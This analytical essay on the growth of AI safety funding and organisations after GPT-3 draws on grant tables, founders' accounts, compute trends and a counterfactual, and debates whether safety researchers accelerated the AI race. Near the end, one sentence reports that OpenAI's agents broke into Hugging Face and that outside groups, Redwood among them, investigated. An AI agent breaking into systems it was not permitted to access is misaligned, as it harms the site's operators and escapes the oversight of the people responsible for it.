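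Open Philanthropy also paid for recruitment years before GPT-3. It gave the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, about $1 million in 2016 and another $1 million in January 2018. In those two years it also gave the center $864,000 for a summer program for talented students. In 2019 it gave the Centre for Effective Altruism about $1.8 million, partly for local community building. A student who came across these ideas at 18 in 2016 would have been 23 in 2021, about the right age to join a new research group.

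If this explanation is right, founders should have cared about AI risk before May 2020, and the evidence fits this well. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had written about it in 2016, Christiano had worked on it for most of a decade, and Shlegeris had spent two years at MIRI. There were also signs that more people wanted to work on alignment than there were places for. Redwood's leaders thought in 2021 that dozens more people would start alignment work if the right institutions existed, and Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship rejected nearly all its applicants that year.

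Field-building explains the timing less well. A steady supply of recruits should produce steady growth, but three technical groups started from 2017 to 2019, and 23 started in 2021 and 2022. Recruits can accumulate for years and then move all at once when someone offers them jobs, but we would still need to explain what created the jobs.

Not every recruit needed years of preparation. Christiano suggested that newcomers read nearly all the public writing on alignment, since there was so little of it. He had found three to six months of teaching himself machine learning useful for getting started. Someone with a technical degree who was alarmed by GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could therefore have been ready for a junior job in 2021, so the presence of trained people that year doesn't prove that older recruitment efforts produced them. The founders' histories are better evidence, and most of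 them begin before GPT-3.

### Timelines that had already shortened

Alternatively, GPT-2 and the scaling laws may have already persuaded people before GPT-3 came out. This fits Anthropic, since GPT-2 had convinced Amodei in 2019 and his colleagues had predicted roughly how well GPT-3 would do. It also fits Open Philanthropy's researchers, who had largely finished their work on computing power and timelines by the summer of 2020.

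GPT-3 is a poor explanation for the whole wave, because several of the people involved did not have short timelines in 2021. Christiano thought transformative AI was probably decades away, and Holden Karnofsky's published estimate had hardly changed since 2016. The timelines of machine learning researchers in general had not moved much by the 2022 survey either.

People who already believed in scaling may still have underestimated how fast progress would be. In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune that the growth in compute catches people off guard, and that progress had been faster than even he and his colleagues expected. For people like them, GPT-3 might have changed how urgent the problem felt, but not whether they considered it a problem.

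### What the same donors gave to other causes

The boom in donors' wealth is the most serious alternative explanation for the 2021 wave. Comparing giving to AI safety with giving to global health would help test it, because GPT-3 gave donors no reason to give more to global health. If giving to both grew equally fast, much of the money for AI safety would probably have come without GPT-3.

Karnofsky and Berger give Open Philanthropy's totals for 2021 and its support for the charities that GiveWell recommends. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records, is followed by a comment that quotes GiveWell's figures for money raised from all donors. In millions of dollars:

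| | 2020 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all causes | over 200 | over 400 | about 2× |
| Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell's recommendations | 100 | 300 | 3× |
| GiveWell, from all donors | 293 | 595 | 2× |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | 12 | 27 | 2.3× |
| The same grants, spread over their terms | 11 | 20 | 1.8× |

Global health therefore grew at least as fast as technical AI safety in 2021. Open Philanthropy's commitment accounts for much of GiveWell's increase, but GiveWell's money from other sources also rose by about half, from $193 million to $295 million. As recently as March 2021, an essay had asked why effective altruism had not grown since 2015, measuring growth mainly by how much money the movement directed.

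Open Philanthropy was expanding across many areas. In 2021 it launched programs on air quality in South Asia and on government aid policy, and 27 more full-time employees joined within about a year. It also created a competition to add $150 million to other foundations' best programs, which was more than all the main donors together gave to technical AI safety in 2022.

Extending the comparison to 2022 gives a rough estimate of how much wealth could explain. Open Philanthropy's total giving grew about 3.25 times from 2020 to 2022, from $200 million to $650 million. At that rate, $12 million for technical AI safety would have grown to $39 million. The actual figure was $47 million, so GPT-3 and anything else specific to AI would explain only the remaining $8 million.

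This calculation overstates the case for wealth, because the total for all causes includes the huge increase for GiveWell's charities. Without them, Open Philanthropy gave something over $100 million in both 2020 and 2021. Those figures are too imprecise to calculate a growth rate, and it had not yet paid out all of the $300 million it promised in 2021. But unless the rounding conceals a large increase, its giving outside GiveWell's charities grew by much less than a factor of two. Its giving to technical AI safety roughly doubled, which kept pace with GiveWell's charities and probably outpaced most other causes.

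Any such comparison has to exclude the Georgetown policy center, which received $38.9 million in August 2021 alone, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the center included, AI funding seems to have grown more than fivefold in 2021, but almost three-quarters of the increase went to the center, which Open Philanthropy had been funding since before GPT-3.

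Biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural pandemics, should be the best comparison because it attracts the same donors for the same reason, concern for humanity's long-term survival. The FTX Future Fund is a useful case because it was new in 2022 and had no earlier commitments. Two years after GPT-3, AI was not its largest area of giving. By the end of June it had given about $30 million to biosecurity, $20 million to AI and $34 million to building up effective altruism. The last figure was slightly more than other donors had given for that purpose in 2020 and 2021 combined.

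Support for individuals looks similar. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals — Work and Study Support* records about $540,000 awarded in December 2021, and a comparable award for AI two months later was $113,000. Single awards prove little, but these show that donors were training newcomers for both fields.

There is no reliable yearly growth rate for biosecurity funding to compare with AI's. Open Philanthropy's downloadable list files many grants under the wrong heading. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found only three grants labelled as AI in the file, when the website showed 107. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* used the file to conclude that FTX had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had in 2022, until the compiler pointed out that a $13 million AI grant was listed under "longtermism". Biosecurity totals from the same file may be just as unreliable.

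Better records would not entirely solve the problem, because in 2020 COVID-19 gave donors an obvious reason to spend more on biosecurity. If biosecurity and AI safety grew equally fast, the cause could be the wealth of their shared donors, or it could be COVID in one field and GPT-3 in the other.

Farm animal welfare had no such shock, but Open Philanthropy's grants for it grew almost as fast as its grants for AI. From 2015 to 2021, the linear trend in yearly grants rose by about $8 million a year for farm animal welfare and $9 million a year for AI. Still, farm animal welfare did not share fully in the boom. *Historical EA funding data* forecast that animal charities would get only about 5% of effective altruist funding in 2022, their smallest share since 2015. FTX's money was going to other causes, and some large animal grants from 2021 were meant to last two or three years.

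Donors' wealth probably explains most of the growth in AI safety funding up to 2022, and their preferences determined which causes got the most. AI funding did eventually grow faster than funding for other causes. In a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, while other causes concerned with the long-term future stayed about level. That period includes the release of ChatGPT, so the increase can't be credited to GPT-3.

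### What founders remember, and who is missing

Founders' stories are evidence about their motives, but people tend to remember events as tidier than they were. Anthropic's founders spoke about 2020 with more urgency after ChatGPT than before it. Amodei also became more open about existential risk. He was guarded on the subject in March 2022, but in July 2023 he told Fortune that such risks were real, though not imminent, and put the chance of things going wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%. He may have learned something in those 16 months, or felt freer to speak. Either way, a later description of what he felt in 2020 is weaker evidence than a document from that year.

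In the same interview he described his group as among the first believers in scaling. This description was flattering by 2023, but OpenAI's papers from 2020 support it.

Accounts from the time, and so the table above, may instead understate GPT-3's importance as a motive, particularly for people who had been following language models closely. People seldom list as a reason something that everyone around them takes for granted. Redwood's leaders, for instance, did not cite GPT-3 in 2021, though their idea of a good project assumed models like it. Anthropic also wanted to avoid adding to the hype, which was a reason not to tell the public that its founders had foreseen how AI would develop.

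Christiano's answers are probably the best testimony available, though they are good evidence only about him. He gave them three months after leaving OpenAI, before anyone knew how important the new groups would become, and he was open about his doubts.

A harder problem is that the cases include only groups that were founded. Suppose 1,000 researchers were impressed by GPT-3 and ten of them started or joined a safety group. Interviews with those ten would make GPT-3 look decisive, even though the other 990 saw the same model and either carried on as before or went to work on making models more capable. The researcher surveys at least include people who did nothing, and they show growing support for safety research between 2016 and 2022 but almost no change in timelines.

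Groups that closed quickly are also less likely to appear on a list made in 2025, and groups that never found funding don't appear at all. A list of new organizations also leaves out any work that GPT-3 may have ended. MIRI had more or less given up on its main line of technical research by mid-2021. If large language models contributed to that, they reduced one kind of safety work while encouraging another.

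### If GPT-3 had come in 2022

Suppose nobody had trained a model of GPT-3's size until May 2022, but GPT-2, the scaling laws, the pandemic and the boom in wealth had all happened as they did. This is a fairly strong assumption, because the scaling laws were public from January 2020 and any company with enough chips could have acted on them, though Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to do so.

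Without GPT-3, ARC would probably look much the same, since Christiano already wanted to return to theory. MATS and Redwood would probably exist too. Redwood's founders had complained about a shortage of places to work, and that shortage would still have existed. Redwood's first project might have used GPT-2, or image classifiers like those that Open Philanthropy's robustness grants supported in early 2021.

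Without GPT-3, EleutherAI would have had nothing to copy. Leahy and Sid Black would then have had no ready-made team for Conjecture, and investors would have had less reason to think that an alignment company could sell anything.

Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. Without GPT-3, some of the group would probably have left OpenAI anyway, but with less to show investors. The founder who had argued for a nonprofit that did only safety research might have won the argument. A smaller Anthropic with less money, started in 2021 or 2022, seems more likely than no Anthropic at all.

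GPT-3's effect on the number of researchers would have been modest. The midpoint estimates are 95 technical researchers for 2020 and 300 for 2022. If the field had grown by 28% a year, the faster of the two rates fitted to its history, it would have reached about 156 in 2022. The remaining increase of roughly 145 would be due to everything that was new after 2020, including GPT-3, FTX and the growth in Open Philanthropy's budget.

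Anthropic and Conjecture together had 25 safety researchers by one 2022 count and about 55 technical staff by another. Many of them would have worked on safety somewhere else if neither company had existed. When Christiano was asked how his own research might turn out to have done harm, his first answer was that he might have crowded out people who would have done it better. Organizations can crowd each other out too, since if one had never existed, its donors and recruits would have been available to others. But GPT-3 also brought in people like Jones and Purohit, and nobody has counted how many. Without GPT-3, a reasonable guess is that the field would have had 225 to 275 people in 2022 instead of 300, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the headcount.

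If GPT-3had come out in May 2022, the founders it inspired would have found it harder to raise money. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies were falling by then, and FTX collapsed that November. The founders of 2021 had a striking new model to point to, and their donors were richer than ever. GPT-3 and the donors' wealth each made the other more useful, so we can't sensibly attribute a fixed percentage of the wave to GPT-3 and the rest to wealth.

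The research would have changed the most. In 2021 and 2022 safety researchers trained large models to be helpful and harmless, paid people to attack them, and watched few-shot learning appear during training. With nothing much bigger than GPT-2, they could have done only crude versions of this work. Open Philanthropy could still have paid for alignment research at universities, but researchers in a program on truthful AI would have had little to study. More of the new recruits would have worked on theory, image classifiers and games, or would have had to play the part of the AI themselves, as volunteers did in Irving and Askell's debates.

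## Did safety work keep pace with capabilities?

GPT-3 gave safety researchers better systems to study, but it showed AI companies what they could gain by building bigger models. From 2020 to 2022, donations for technical safety grew about as fast as the cost of training the largest models, though they started very small. The number of safety researchers grew more slowly. Some people in the field think safety researchers sped up the AI race, first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then by founding Anthropic.

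### Compute, money and staff

Compute grew fastest. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tracks the ten language models with the most training compute at any given time. From mid-2020 to May 2024, the training compute of this top ten grew about fivefold a year (90% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.3 times).

Training compute grew more slowly in the two years after GPT-3, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. That is an eightfold increase in 22 months, or about threefold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, which brings the average since GPT-3 back up to about 4.5-fold a year.

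Training spending rose more slowly than compute because chips improved. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. By the rough totals above, donations for technical safety also grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2020 to 2022. The close match is partly luck, since the first figure describes a long trend and the second a two-year jump.

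Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that OpenAI spent between $15 million and $130 million on compute for GPT-3, including failed attempts and early experiments. Its central estimate of about $49 million is roughly three times what donors gave to technical AI safety in 2020.

Private investment in AI companies was larger still. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) gave a total of $93.5 billion for 2021, more than double the 2020 figure. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) raised the 2021 total to $125.4 billion, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade*, and reported a fall to $91.9 billion in 2022. Investment doubled from 2020 to 2022 if the original 2020 figure was right, or grew by about half if that figure needed a similar correction.

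| | 2020 | 2022 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest language model, in operations | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1× |
| Private investment in AI | $45–60 billion | $92 billion | 1.2× to 1.4× |
| Donations for technical safety | $15 million | $89 million | 2.4× |
| Technical safety researchers | 60–130 | 200–400 | about 1.8× |

Safety donations grew faster than private investment but were still about a thousandth of it in 2022. The comparison is loose because much of the investment went to companies that had nothing to do with large language models, and the total leaves out what Google and other large companies spent on their own research.

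Staff numbers are the weakest part of the comparison. In McAleese's 2025 count of the field, technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, and one reader guessed that capabilities staff were growing by 30–40%. The reader pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025 (equivalent to 78% a year), that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled (at least 32% a year), and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years (41% a year). The employee totals also include salespeople and the companies' own safety researchers.

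The 21% figure is no more reliable, because McAleese's constant-size rule makes past growth look slower. For 2022 to 2025 alone, the headcounts give about 26% a year, which is still below the reader's range. But from 2020 to 2022 the safety field grew by something like 75% a year, probably faster than AI research as a whole. Safety's share of AI researchers may therefore have risen before ChatGPT and fallen afterward. Even a modest difference in growth rates compounds. Over ten years, a field growing by 21% a year becomes nearly seven times as large, while one growing by 35% becomes twenty times as large.

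Headcounts also exclude most of the cost of capabilities work. Rethink Priorities counts only 25 people on GPT-3's core team, fewer than the number of technical safety researchers in 2020. In a typical project to build such a model, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

### The charge against the safety researchers

According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, AI researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot for training one model. Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in the supercomputer Microsoft was building for OpenAI. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, which would give it a lead and time to work on safety.

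Critics reply that the plan produced a race instead of a lead. Google had invented the Transformer and had plenty of chips and money, but its leaders were not convinced that scaling language models was worth the cost. Amodei's team produced and published the evidence they lacked. Several of its members then started a rival company, so two laboratories with similar skills were competing for the same customers and investors. The critics think this left the world less time to prepare, and that people in AI safety were slow to object because they trusted those responsible.

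### Would scaling have come anyway?

The best evidence on this question comes from Ben Cottier, who studied how GPT-3's methods spread to other developers. He supports the critics on one important point, finding that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model but did not know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models improved. However, he also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws within about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

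Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, also tried to work out how early GPT-3 was. He combined three estimates:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 came out. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Allowing for the fact that some models are always well above the trend, he got a date only 2 months after GPT-3. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about 12 months early. He gave this 20%.

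The weighted average is (0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12), or about 11 months. More than two-thirds of it comes from the first estimate, which Cottier thought was probably too late. The second estimate, which he considered closest to what he wanted to measure, suggests that GPT-3 was only 2 months early.

Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, again with a range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

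Irving's account suggests that DeepMind would have built large models without GPT-3. It is a weaker defense of safety researchers, because the DeepMind team wanted the models for alignment methods of the kind Irving had worked on at OpenAI. Hao reports that Irving brought a memo to DeepMind arguing for larger language models. If safety researchers started the work at both companies, neither company's progress shows what would have happened without them.

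If GPT-3 sped up large models by six months, that could have helped or hurt safety work, depending on whether later models also came sooner. If every later model arrived six months earlier, including any dangerous ones, safety researchers lost six months of preparation and gained no extra time with large models. But if chips and money limited the later models anyway, GPT-3 gave researchers six more months to study systems too weak to do great harm.

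The compute records fit the second possibility somewhat better. Epoch AI projected growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 and came close to the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Projections based only on models from before GPT-3 gave a wider range, but the later models were consistent with it. So GPT-3 did not obviously make compute grow faster, though Epoch could not rule out some acceleration, and GPT-3 may have helped keep the trend going.

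Paul Christiano has defended early scaling for a similar reason. He argued that if developers had held back while chips kept improving, someone could later have scaled up much more suddenly, leaving less time to react. Judging a period in which he had taken part, he guessed in hindsight that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. The critics answer that training larger models also leads manufacturers to build more chips, so early scaling reduces the surplus of unused computing power less than it seems to.

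ChatGPT probably sped up the race more than GPT-3 did. Hao writes that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, responded to GPT-3 by proposing that the company pool its computing power to train one giant model, and that Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei's group had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI built ChatGPT with a successor to GPT-3 and trained it with human feedback, and safety researchers had helped to start both lines of work.

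### What Anthropic added

Anthropic did little to speed up the race before ChatGPT, since it delayed releasing Claude and generally did not publish research on making models more capable. In April 2023, however, TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than any then available and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. As of 2026, Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

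The company's original defense, that safety research needs frontier models, justifies only part of this growth. Anthropic got its early results on safety training with a 52-billion-parameter model, when the largest language model had ten times as many parameters. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to use frontier models to help with alignment research but to do "no large training runs" of its own, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. This approach still depends on frontier models, but people other than safety researchers can build them.

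Anthropic's leaders also argue that a careful company can change how its competitors behave. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not releasing models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Christiano thought such policies reduced risk but could not replace regulation. Others objected that calling the policy "responsible scaling" took for granted that a company could keep scaling responsibly. Anthropic probably influenced what its competitors promised, but there is less evidence that it slowed them down, since Epoch AI still estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

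### The money in 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than 900 times what donors gave to technical safety in 2022.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion in total at that price. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it adds one to three shares for each share its employees pledge to charity.

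It is too early to count any of this as money for AI safety. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports Amodei's concern that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society", which points toward fighting inequality at least as much as toward alignment research. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for donations.

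Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is already spending far more. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for technical safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026. From 2024 to 2026, that is again growth of about 2.4-fold a year. This time the funder explicitly gives AI progress as one reason. The head of the program cites shorter timelines, AI agents that write software and AI companies' growing revenue. Another reason is an expected wave of new donations, which existing groups will need time to prepare for.

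In July 2026, a month after it was founded, Resolution received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Of this, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The full grant is more than donors gave to all technical safety work from 2020 to 2022, when long grants are spread over their terms. The funder made its decision six weeks after the first conversation.

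Redwood Research also has much more funding now than in its first two years, when it received about $21 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a grant of $36 million. Coefficient Giving itself reports more than $70 million over two years, so Stan's figure may cover a single year.

OpenAI had brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan argues that such independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies being investigated. Pollard says that Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. That removes a personal conflict of interest, but a crash in AI shares could still leave safety groups short of money, as FTX's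 collapse did in 2022.
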